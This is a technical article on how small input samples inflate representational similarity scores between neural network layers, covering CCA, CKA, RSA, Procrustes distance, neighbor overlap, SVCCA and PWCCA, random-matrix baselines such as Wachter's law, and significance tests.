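# Spurious similarity when comparing neural network representations from finite samples

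## What similarity scores measure and how a small sample misleads them

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which feed the next layer. A representational similarity score is a single number that measures how alike two layers are. To compute it, researchers run the same inputs through both layers and compare the activations. The layers can come from two different networks, or from one network before and after further training. Researchers can also compare a layer with a brain area, using the recorded activity of its neurons.

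People use these scores to support several kinds of claim. The best known is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network handles images and the other text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes a growing literature that uses similarity scores to study this hypothesis. Engineers who fine-tune a model (train it a little further on a narrower task) may take a score near one as a sign that a layer hasn't changed. Neuroscientists and psychologists use the scores to argue that a network represents things as people do. And when an interpretability researcher works out how one model encodes something, a high score between that model and another is a reason to expect the finding to apply to both.

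Each of these inferences assumes that unrelated layers would score low. With few inputs and many activations per layer, they often don't.

### Two tables whose columns do not line up

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a representation matrix as the table of a layer's activations, with one row per input and one column per feature, or neuron. All the scores start from this matrix. It has n rows and d columns, where d is the layer's width. For example, running 1,000 sentences through a layer of width 768 gives a matrix with n = 1,000 and d = 768.

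Subtracting one such table from the other, entry by entry, is not a meaningful comparison, because column 5 in one network has no particular relation to column 5 in another. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in it fixes the order of the neurons. A network can also spread a concept over many neurons, as a direction in the space of activations, instead of keeping it in one. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse, leaves the output unchanged.

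Trained networks do seem to use this freedom. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small language models that differed only in their random seed. After Oskin aligned two of them by the directions each uses to predict the next word, the directions in which one represented concepts were about 90° from the other's, as they would be in two unrelated networks. Two layers may also differ in width, in which case the tables have different shapes.

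The rows do match. Row 17 is the same sentence in both tables, and every score below depends on that.

Anyone who designs a score therefore has to decide which differences between two tables to ignore. Reordering the neurons plainly shouldn't count, and most researchers would also ignore rotations and a rescaling of the whole table. They disagree about arbitrary invertible linear maps, which can stretch some directions and squash others. Some early work held that a score should ignore these maps too, since the next layer could undo them. Kornblith and colleagues disagree because stretching affects training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. They also found that networks trained from different starting points have similar high-variance directions, so a score that ignores stretching misses something the networks share.

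### Five scores

Let X and Y be the two representation matrices, with each column's mean subtracted from its entries. Let ‖·‖ denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. K and L are n × n Gram matrices. Entry (i, j) of K is the dot product of rows i and j of X, which measures how similar the layer's representations of inputs i and j are. L is the equivalent for Y.

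**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over w, v of corr(Xw, Yv)

It then finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and continues until the narrower matrix has no directions left. The similarity score is usually the mean of the ρᵢ or of their squares. Two representations get a perfect score when an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025) center their review, *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, on a geometric interpretation, in which the columns of each matrix span a subspace and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces.

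**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares the Gram matrices:

CKA = tr(KL) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA equals one when the two layers give the same pattern of dot products between inputs, up to an overall scale. Statisticians have known the same quantity as the RV coefficient since the 1970s. CKA weights each direction in proportion to its variance, whereas CCA weights all directions equally, so the two scores can differ greatly. For example, if a layer has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance and we multiply one of them by 100, CCA between the old layer and the new one is still 1, but CKA is about 0.10.

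**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. For each layer, researchers compute a dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, often one minus the correlation between their two rows. They then take the rank correlation between the two lists of dissimilarities:

RSA = Spearman correlation of D_X(i, j) and D_Y(i, j), over all pairs i < j

Two layers agree perfectly when they rank the pairs of inputs in the same order, from most alike to least alike. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA when it uses Euclidean distances and an extra centering step. This holds for versions of RSA that compare the distances themselves, not their ranks.

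**Procrustes distance** is what remains after rotating or reflecting one table to fit the other as closely as possible:

distance = min over rotations and reflections Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = (‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*)^½

Here ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A distance of zero means that a rotation or reflection maps one representation exactly onto the other. According to *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), researchers commonly scale both matrices to norm one first, which puts the squared distance between 0 and 2.

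**Neighbor overlap (mKNN)** disregards everything except who is close to whom. For each input i, find the k inputs nearest to it in X, do the same in Y, and count how many appear in both sets:

mKNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The score is one when every input keeps the same k nearest neighbors, whatever happens to the distances.

Because the columns already have mean zero, adding the same vector to every row changes none of these scores. They differ in what else leaves them unchanged:

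| Score | Reordering features | Rotating | Rescaling the whole matrix | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| RSA, correlation distance | unchanged | can change | unchanged | can change |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Procrustes, both matrices at norm one | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
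| Neighbor overlap, Euclidean distance | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

### The value wanted and the value computed

Researchers who compare two networks' activations on 500 photographs usually want to know how alike the networks are on photographs in general. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) make this distinction between sample and population precise by treating the inputs as random draws from some distribution. The population value of a score is what its formula gives when the averages run over the whole distribution. A published score is an estimate of that value, computed by putting n sampled inputs into the same formula.

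An estimate can be wrong in two ways. It varies from sample to sample, so another 500 photographs would give a different number. It can also be biased, meaning that it is too high or too low on average, and repeating the experiment at the same n doesn't fix that. Xiong and colleagues trace the bias in CKA to its formula, which averages over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The dot product of a row with itself is large in any network, so the diagonals of K and L agree no matter what the two layers represent. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance, so corrections such as debiased CKA can reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

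Sampling can also lower a score. A brain recording captures only some of the neurons in an area. The two terms in CKA's denominator then include comparisons of each recorded neuron with itself, which make the denominator too large and the score too small.

### Predicting from noise

Ordinary regression shows why unrelated tables can get high scores. Suppose we predict the heights of 101 people from 50 columns of random numbers. The columns contain no information about height, but their best-fitting weighted sum will still explain about half the variance in these heights. With 100 columns, it will explain all of it.

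After subtracting the mean, the 101 heights form a vector in a 100-dimensional space. The fitted values are that vector's projection onto the subspace spanned by the predictors, and R², the share of variance explained, is the squared cosine of the angle between the vector and its projection (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). Fifty random columns span 50 of the 100 dimensions, so on average they capture half of the vector's squared length, which gives an average R² of 0.5. With n samples, d noise predictors explain d/(n − 1) of the variance on average. Once d reaches n − 1, they span the whole space and the fit is perfect.

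The textbook also states that R² follows a Beta distribution with parameters d/2 and (n − 1 − d)/2 when the predictors have no real effect and the errors are normal. For 101 people and 50 predictors, this means a typical R² of 0.50, give or take 0.07. With 1,001 people, it drops to 0.05, give or take 0.01. *Connecting model-based and model-free approaches to linear least squares regression* (2018) derives the same distribution for any fixed target, however structured, when the predictors are white noise, so the heights don't have to be random.

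CCA in effect repeats this regression once for each independent direction in the narrower matrix, using the other matrix as the predictors. So two unrelated layers of width 768, compared on 1,000 inputs, have an average squared canonical correlation of about 768/999, or 0.77, even though the population value is zero.

Beyond that point, CCA carries no information. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unchanged by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish any two full-rank representations whose width is at least the number of inputs, because a linear map can turn any table with that many independent columns into any other such table. They add that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples, so a score of this kind could need more inputs than the training set contains.

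### The chance baseline and shuffled rows

The 0.77 above is a chance baseline, the score to expect from two unrelated representations at the given n and d. A raw score is hard to interpret without this baseline. For example, an average squared correlation of 0.80 would be strong evidence of similarity if the baseline were 0.05, but almost none if it were 0.77.

Baselines differ from score to score. For neighbor overlap, Gröger and colleagues derive a baseline of k/(n − 1), since each of the other n − 1 inputs has that probability of being among the k neighbors by chance. With ten neighbors and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.01. This baseline doesn't depend on layer width, but the baseline of ordinary CKA rises with width at a fixed n. A chart of CKA against model size can therefore slope upward even when the representations aren't converging, because bigger models tend to have wider layers.

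When no formula for the baseline is available, researchers can estimate it by shuffling. They keep X fixed, put the rows of Y in random order so that matching rows no longer come from the same input, and recompute the score. This changes only the pairing of inputs and preserves everything within each table, including its width, its variances and the correlations among its features. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times gives the permutation null, the distribution of scores when inputs are not matched. The share of shuffled scores at or above the real score serves as a p-value. Calibrated scores build on the same idea by using the upper end of the distribution as a new zero point.

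Ciszewski, Söhl and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for no effect in regression problems*, applied the procedure to very small samples. They generated a target that two predictors determined almost exactly, and fitted a neural network to ten samples of ten points each. In five of the ten samples, at least one of 200 shuffled versions got a higher R² than the true pairing. Ten points were too few to reliably distinguish a real, nearly noise-free relationship from the network's ability to fit arbitrary data.

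The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is not true of consecutive frames from one video, for example. Passing it also requires little similarity, since two image networks with nothing in common except a response to overall brightness would pass easily.

### Width and effective dimension

A layer's width is the number of columns in the table, but its activations may vary along far fewer directions. The usual measure of this effective dimension is the participation ratio, (tr K)²/‖K‖², where K is the centered Gram matrix. It equals d when all d directions carry equal variance and 1 when a single direction carries all the variance.

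In trained networks, the effective dimension can be far below the width. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured the final layers of six language models. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has a width of 768 and an effective dimension of 1.4. Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model from Alibaba, has a width of 3,584 and an effective dimension of 19. Pythia-70m had the highest effective dimension, 113, although it was the narrowest of the six, with a width of 512. Effective dimension has to be measured for each model and layer because it can vary even within the same architecture. Oskin's models had the same size and width as GPT-2 small, but their effective dimension was about ten in the middle layers and seventy or more at the end.

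A small sample also makes a layer's effective dimension look too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that, under simplifying assumptions, the reciprocal of the measured value is roughly the reciprocal of the true value plus 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. There is a further term if the neurons are themselves a sample. A layer with a true effective dimension of 100 will therefore appear to have a dimension of about 50 when measured with 100 inputs. The team found the same shortfall in Llama 3, a Meta language model with layers 4,096 wide, when they used only a tenth of their 483 sentences per language.

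CCA weights all directions equally, so its chance baseline depends on width, whereas CKA weights directions by variance, so its baseline depends on effective dimension. On 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers with the same width and effective dimension as the last layer of GPT-2 small would score 0.77 on squared CCA and almost 0 on CKA.

Chance would have little effect on a CKA score for the last layer of GPT-2 small, but the score would mostly measure similarity along two directions that hardly affect what the model predicts. Quemy found that removing the variation along these two directions, which hold 90% of the layer's variance, did no harm to the model's predictions on a test passage. Nudging the activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output about a fifth as much as nudging them along random ones. To keep prediction error close to normal, each of the six models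 needed 70 to 90% of its width.

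## Canonical correlations between two unrelated random matrices

Suppose every entry of two networks' representation matrices is drawn independently from a normal distribution. The true canonical correlations are then all zero, and any correlation found is an artifact of the sample. Mathematicians understand this case almost completely. Let the matrices have S rows, one per input, and K and M columns, with K no larger than M. In their review, Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulate K = 100, M = 150 and S = 500. The squared canonical correlations in such a sample average 0.30, and the largest is close to 0.75.

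### Why the subspaces lie close together

The columns of X and Y are vectors in a 500-dimensional space, with one dimension per input. X's columns span a 100-dimensional subspace U, and Y's columns span a 150-dimensional subspace V. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between U and V, starting with the smallest angle.

Two random lines in 500 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an average squared cosine of 1/500. But V spans 150 of the 500 dimensions, so any vector chosen without reference to V has about 30% of its squared length in V, as in regression on noise. CCA instead finds the vector in U that lies closest to V, and about 75% of that vector's squared length is in V.

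The average takes only a few steps to derive. Let P and Q be the matrices that project onto U and V. The squared canonical correlations are the nonzero eigenvalues of PQ, so their sum is tr(PQ). If V has a random orientation, no direction is special, and the average of Q must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is M, so the multiple is M/S. Therefore

E[tr(PQ)] = (M/S) · tr(P) = KM/S

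and dividing by the K correlations gives a mean of M/S. The width of the narrower layer drops out. Subtracting the column means uses up one dimension, which changes S to S − 1. Only one of the two subspaces needs a random orientation, so the result also holds for real activations compared with pure noise.

The average hardly varies between samples, so reproducing it is not evidence of similarity. In the example, its standard deviation is about 0.003, so a researcher who repeated the experiment with fresh inputs would get 0.30 again.

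If K + M exceeds S, the two subspaces must share at least K + M − S dimensions, just as two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space must share at least a line. Each shared dimension gives a correlation of exactly 1. For two unrelated layers of width 768 on 1,000 inputs, centering leaves 999 dimensions, so 537 of the 768 canonical correlations equal 1. The other 231 squared correlations average about 0.23, so the mean of all 768 squared correlations is the 0.77 found earlier. *High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016) notes that once a single layer is wider than the sample, infinitely many pairs of weight vectors reach a correlation of 1.

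### Wachter's law

The whole histogram of squared correlations is predictable too. Write a = K/S and b = M/S, and suppose that a + b is less than 1. As K, M and S grow in fixed proportion, the histogram settles into a shape that Wachter published in 1980:

f(x) = √((x − λ₋)(λ₊ − x)) / (2πa · x(1 − x)), for x between λ₋ and λ₊

λ± = (√(a(1 − b)) ± √(b(1 − a)))²

In the example, a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, so the edges are 0.013 and 0.747. Even the smallest of the 100 squared correlations is therefore usually above 0.01, and the largest corresponds to an unsquared correlation of 0.86.

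The formula depends only on the ratios a and b, so doubling both the layer widths and the number of inputs leaves the histogram unchanged. If the widths stay fixed, the spurious squared correlations shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S, but bringing the upper edge in the example down to 0.05 would still take about 10,000 inputs. The upper edge reaches 1 when S equals K + M, so two unrelated layers of equal width can appear to share a direction perfectly even when there are twice as many inputs as features in each layer.

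The law also fits some real data. Bykhovskaya and Gorin compared the weekly returns of 80 stocks that follow the business cycle with those of 80 that don't, over 521 weeks. Most of the squared correlations followed Wachter's curve, whose upper edge is about 0.52 for these sizes. Three were clearly separate from it, which they interpret as real links between the two groups.

### Adding one real signal

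Now let one weighted sum of X's features have a true squared correlation r with one weighted sum of Y's, and leave everything else unrelated. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors*, worked out where the largest sample value ends up for normally distributed data. The answer depends on whether r exceeds a threshold:

r_c = √(ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)))

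Below the threshold, the largest squared correlation stays at Wachter's upper edge, just as it would with no signal. Above it, the largest value separates from the rest and settles at

γ = r(1 − a + a/r)(1 − b + b/r)

The formulas in Bykhovskaya and Gorin's review look different but reduce to these.

In the example, the threshold for the squared correlation is 0.33. If two layers shared a direction with a true correlation of 0.55, which most researchers would call substantial, the squared correlation would be 0.30 and the canonical correlations would look like noise. Bykhovskaya and Gorin cite work by Johnstone and Onatski indicating that no test based on the canonical correlations can reliably detect a signal this weak.

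A signal above the threshold shows up, but inflated. With r = 0.50, γ is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 0.78. Multiplying out the formula helps to show why:

γ = (1 − a)(1 − b)r + [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] + ab/r

For r = 0.50, the three terms are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.12. The second term depends only on the sizes of the matrices.

Bao and colleagues checked the theory on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 5,000 samples of two matrices, one with 500 features and the other with 1,000. They planted four signals, with squared correlations of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16. The threshold was about 0.17 and the upper edge 0.50. The theory predicts squared sample correlations near 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54 for the three stronger signals, and a value at the edge for the weakest. The simulations matched these predictions.

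Since γ rises steadily with r above the threshold, a researcher can run the formula backwards. If z is the largest squared correlation in the sample and it lies above λ₊, the estimate of the true value is

r = [z − a − b + 2ab + √((z − λ₋)(z − λ₊))] / (2(1 − a)(1 − b))

This turns 0.78 back into 0.50, but the estimate is less precise than the observed value. Near r = 0.50, an error of 0.02 in z becomes an error of about 0.06 in r.

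There is no comparable fix for the directions. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026) proved in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* that when K, M and S grow together, the fitted canonical variables do not converge to the true ones but stay at a fixed angle to them. With r = 0.50 in the running example, the angle is about 39° for the narrower matrix and 42° for the wider one. So even when CCA correctly finds that two networks share something, the fitted weights may describe what they share poorly.

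### Testing for a relationship

The largest squared correlation between unrelated matrices varies a little around the upper edge. Its fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, which also describes the largest eigenvalue of many other kinds of random matrix. Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, turned this into a practical approximation for CCA. To a first approximation, the test statistic is

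S^(2/3) · (z − λ₊) / c, where c³ = λ₊²(1 − λ₊)² / √(ab(1 − a)(1 − b))

and the relationship is significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds about 0.98, or at the 1% level if it exceeds 2.02. In the example, the 5% cut-off for z is about 0.756. A signal with r = 0.50 gives 0.78, plus or minus 0.02, so it would usually pass. Johnstone's version applies the same idea to log(z/(1 − z)), and according to *On the Domain of Attraction of a Tracy-Widom Law* (2015) it is fairly accurate even for small matrices.

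*Approximate null distribution of the largest root in multivariate analysis* (2010) gives an example with four variables in one set, five in the other and 138 observations. The squared canonical correlations were 0.923, 0.554, 0.056 and 0.008. The largest was clearly significant, since the 1% cut-off was 0.184. The paper tests the second as if it were the largest correlation in a slightly smaller problem. This conservative test has a cut-off of 0.166, which 0.554 easily exceeds.

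A test on the largest correlation works well when two layers share a single strong link. If they share many weak links, none may exceed the threshold, but together they can raise the average. Yang and Pan (2015), in *Independence Test for High Dimensional Data Based on Regularized Canonical Correlation Coefficients*, therefore test the mean of the squared correlations, which is close to normally distributed when the data sets are independent. In simulations with independent data, their test wrongly rejected independence 4.5 to 5.2% of the time at a nominal 5% level, with sizes ranging from 10 and 20 features on 40 samples to 250 and 500 features on 1,000 samples. However, this test can miss a single strong link, because one signal among a hundred correlations barely changes the mean.

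For wide data, Yang and Pan add a constant t to the variances of X, so that its covariance matrix always has an inverse. With inputs as rows, their regularized statistic is

T = (1/K) · tr[(XᵀX/S + tI)⁻¹ · XᵀQX/S]

where Q again projects onto the subspace spanned by Y's columns. X can now have more features than there are inputs. The catch is that Y enters the formula only through Q. If Y has at least S linearly independent features, they span the whole space, Q is the identity matrix, and Y drops out. T is then the same whether Y is a copy of X or pure noise, so the test has no power at all. The paper's theorems include this case, but they describe the distribution of T when the data are independent, which is no help if T takes the same value when they aren't.

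The regularized test is therefore useful when one layer is wider than the sample and the other is narrower. Regularizing both layers would make the statistic depend on both again, but the score would no longer be invariant to every invertible linear map. The expected value of T under independence depends on the true covariance of X, which is hard to estimate. Yang and Pan either assume that most of the covariances are near zero or split the sample in two and take a difference in which the unknown term cancels. This split doesn't check the fitted directions on new data.

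### Checking the directions on new inputs

Held-out evaluation removes the upward bias that comes from fitting and measuring canonical correlations on the same inputs. A researcher fits the canonical weights on one set of inputs, keeps them fixed, and measures the correlation between the two weighted sums on new inputs. If the layers are unrelated, this correlation averages zero at any width, with a standard deviation of about one over the square root of the number of new inputs, so the researcher does not need Wachter's law to calculate a baseline.

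Held-out values err in the other direction. The true first canonical correlation is by definition the highest that any pair of directions can reach in the population, so imperfect directions will on average fall short of it. The angles from Bykhovskaya and Gorin's theory make it possible to calculate by how much. For normal data the tilt is somewhat worse on new inputs than on the old ones: the squared tangent of the angle grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a) for X and 1/(1 − b) for Y. For K = 100, M = 150 and 500 inputs in the fit, the large-sample values are:

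| True squared correlation | Largest value in the fitted sample | Same directions on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.33 (the threshold) | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The held-out column is useful for detecting dependence, even though it estimates the true values poorly. With r = 0.50, the held-out correlation is about 0.36 before squaring. On 500 new inputs, its standard error under independence would be 0.045, which would put it eight standard errors from zero. The in-sample value of 0.78 is only slightly above what noise produces.

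Holding out inputs for testing leaves fewer for fitting, though. If the researcher has only 500 inputs and fits on half of them, then a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, and the detection threshold rises to 1. The fitted directions would be nearly useless for any signal short of a perfect one, and the held-out correlation would be near zero even for layers with a lot in common. A low held-out score is evidence of dissimilarity only if the fit used many more inputs than the two layers have features combined.

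### Where activations break the assumptions

The formulas for the edges, the threshold and the Tracy–Widom cut-off don't require normal data. Yang (2021), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors*, proved the Tracy–Widom law for unrelated data without assuming normality. The proof requires that K + M is smaller than S, the samples are independent, and each table is a linear transformation of a table of independent entries. Extreme entries must also be rare enough that the probability of an entry exceeding s falls faster than 1/s⁴. Ma and Yang (2022), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations*, extended the threshold result to non-normal data under a similar condition.

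Correlations among a layer's features and differences in their variances don't affect the canonical correlations, because CCA is invariant to invertible linear maps. If some neurons never fire or duplicate others, K and M should be the numbers of linearly independent features, not the numbers of columns.

The assumption that samples are independent is a more serious problem. Photographs drawn at random satisfy it, but neighboring words in a passage and patches of one image do not. A thousand tokens from ten documents may carry much less information than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents, and the true chance baseline can then be well above M/S. Bykhovskaya and Gorin's 2026 paper allows for dependence between samples in either the signal or the noise, but not in both.

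Activations are also unlikely to be linear transformations of independent entries. All the neurons in a layer respond to the same input, often through functions that cut off negative values. A linear map can remove the correlations between their activations, but other kinds of dependence usually remain. If a few activations are far larger than the rest, they may also violate the condition on extreme values.

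For any two centered tables with K and M linearly independent columns, where M is at most S − 1, the mean squared canonical correlation averages exactly M/(S − 1) over all possible shuffles of one table's rows. This holds however the activations are distributed, and the proof is the same as before, with random shuffles in place of random orientations. The largest correlation has no such guarantee, so for activations it is safer to take its cut-off from the permutation null than from the Tracy–Widom formula. If the inputs come in groups, such as passages of equal length, the shuffle should move whole groups.

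The threshold and the inflation formula assume a fixed, small number of shared directions in a large amount of noise. Trained networks probably violate this assumption more than any other, because two networks trained on the same task may well share a sizable fraction of their directions. Bykhovskaya and Gorin explain that a more complicated law then replaces Wachter's, and in their 2025 review they knew of no optimal method for recovering the true correlations in that case. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA both average canonical correlations across a whole layer, though in different ways. For such averages, the score for unrelated layers is known exactly, but there is no established formula for correcting the score of related layers.

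## Layers of image classifiers compared with SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Statisticians have used CCA since 1936. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) were the first to compare the layers of deep networks with it, using a version they introduced in *SVCCA*. They worked mostly with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

### The SVCCA algorithm

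SVCCA is short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It trims each layer before comparing the two:

1. Run the same inputs through both layers and subtract each column's mean.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each table, which finds uncorrelated directions and orders them by how much the activations vary along them. Keep the leading directions that together account for 99% of the variation, and drop the rest.
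3. Run CCA on the two trimmed tables.
4. Average the canonical correlations, without squaring them.

The paper's appendix applies the 99% threshold to the sum of the singular values, although variance is proportional to their squares. This keeps more directions than a 99% variance rule would. If a layer had singular values of 100 and 5, the first direction would hold 99.75% of the variance but only 95% of the sum, so the appendix's rule would keep both.

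Raghu and colleagues trimmed the layers because CCA doesn't show how much each direction matters to a layer. Their example compares a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers. Both larger layers contain the first layer's 50 dimensions, but the other 150 are noise in one and useful features in the other. CCA gives identical results for the two. If the noise has low variance, trimming removes it and distinguishes the two cases.

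### Layers that settle from the bottom up

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared each layer at several points in training with its final state. The layers nearest the input approached their final representations first, and later layers followed roughly in order, except at the very top. A recurrent network (an LSTM) showed a similar pattern on text.

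This suggested a training method called Freeze Training, in which each layer stops updating at a fixed point in training, starting with the lowest layers. In both image networks, the method saved computation and also seemed to improve accuracy on new images, based on curves averaged over ten runs.

A NeurIPS 2017 reviewer of the paper asked whether the pattern was general or came from the structure of convolutional networks, whose early layers have fewer parameters. The LSTM result is some evidence that it is more general.

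### Weighting the directions

A year later, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical variable of X, scaled to length one, and let xⱼ be the j-th column of X. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

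A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the activity of X's neurons. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two layers can change the score.

Morcos and colleagues expected a plain average of the canonical correlations to underestimate similarity, because a layer seems to contain both signal and noise and the average weights them equally. When they compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of training, many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had leveled off. They then picked the 100 directions that had settled most by the middle of training and the 100 that had settled least. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second soon lost its correlation with the layer.

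In a test on simulated layers of 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs, the plain average of the CCA correlations dropped sharply as the number of shared dimensions fell. SVCCA did somewhat better, and PWCCA stayed fairly level. But the simulated noise had much lower variance than the signal, so a score that favors high-variance directions was bound to do well. Quemy's results for GPT-2 small show that high-variance directions aren't always important.

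Weighting also does not correct for similarity that arises by chance. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the dot products and correlations in the PWCCA formula turns it into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. On noise, that share equals, on average, the unweighted mean of the squared correlations.

### Networks that generalize and networks that memorize

A large enough network can learn random labels, but only by memorizing the training images. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly permuted labels, using the same permutation for all five. Every network reached nearly zero training error. The team then measured the PWCCA distance (one minus the PWCCA score) between pairs of networks at each layer.

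In the early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar. In the later layers, networks trained on correct labels were clearly more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. Surprisingly, two memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on correct labels. At the output, both groups agreed closely on the training images, but only the networks trained on correct labels agreed on the test images.

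Wider networks were also more alike after training. As width increased, the distance between trained networks fell from about 0.47 to 0.28, while the distance between untrained networks fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

### How many inputs per neuron

Neither paper gives a minimum number of inputs per neuron. The code, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), came with tutorials. One of them, notebook.community's *Introduction*, recommends using five to ten times as many inputs as neurons and comparing the result with a baseline computed at the same sample size.

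The second recommendation matters more. By Wachter's law, with ten inputs per neuron, two unrelated layers of equal width have an average canonical correlation of about 0.27 and a largest one of about 0.60. With five inputs per neuron, the average is about 0.39 and the largest is about 0.80.

The tutorial compares two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a layer of 500 neurons and 10,000 images. The baseline is Gaussian noise of the same size:

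| Score | Trained networks | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all canonical correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Average of the 20 largest | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA, keeping 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

Even with 20 inputs per neuron, noise scores nearly half as high as the trained networks under plain CCA. PWCCA raises the trained networks' score but does not change the noise score. SVCCA lowers the noise score because it compares 20 directions instead of 500. The usual 99% cut-off would keep many more directions, since these 20 account for only about half of the sum of the singular values.

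### Image positions as extra samples

A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters at every position in an image. Its output for one image is a grid of h × w positions, with c numbers, called channels, at each position. Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to turn this into a table:

- Each position becomes a row, so n images give n × h × w rows and c columns. This works if both layers have the same grid.
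- Each image stays one row, with h × w × c columns. This also works for layers with different grids.

The choice greatly changes the ratio of inputs to features. Another of the tutorials, notebook.community's *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, uses 1,000 images and a layer with a 16 × 16 grid and 64 channels. The first method gives 256,000 rows and 64 columns. The second gives 1,000 rows and 16,384 columns, which is far too many columns for CCA.

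The first method treats each position as an additional input because each responds to a different patch of the image. These inputs are not independent, since neighboring patches overlap and distant parts of a photograph often share lighting, color and texture. Raghu and colleagues plotted the covariances between positions for one channel of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found them substantial across the whole grid.

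A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a feature's activations at any two positions in the same image have correlation r, and that different images are independent. If two such features are unrelated, the products of their activations at different positions have correlation r². For estimating the correlation between the features, p positions are then worth

p / (1 + (p − 1)r²)

independent samples. With 256 positions and r = 0.3, each image is worth about 11 samples. A finer grid would barely help, because the value can never exceed 1/r².

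With 1,000 images and 64 channels, this still leaves plenty of data. With 50 images, the table would have 12,800 rows, or 200 per channel, but these would be equivalent to only about 540 independent samples, or eight per channel. The average squared correlation between unrelated layers would be about 0.12, rather than the 0.005 expected if all the rows were independent.

The tutorial reports that the results barely change when half the rows are dropped, and attributes this to having many more rows than channels. The results would be just as stable if neighboring positions were redundant, so halving the number of images would be a better check. Averaging each channel over all positions, as Morcos and colleagues did, avoids this redundancy but discards information about where in the image a feature appeared.

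### When a layer is as wide as the sample

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unchanged by invertible linear maps is the same for all layers at least as wide as the sample. The proof is short. Let X and Y be any two n × d matrices of rank n, and let s be a score satisfying s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible d × d matrix A.

To prove that s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, add d − n rows to X that form a basis for the vectors orthogonal to all of its rows. This gives an invertible d × d matrix X′. Do the same to Y to get Y′, and let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This A is invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so

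s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

If Z is a copy of X and Y is pure noise, comparing X with Y gives the same perfect score as comparing X with Z. When the columns have mean zero, this problem starts at a width of n − 1, the highest possible rank.

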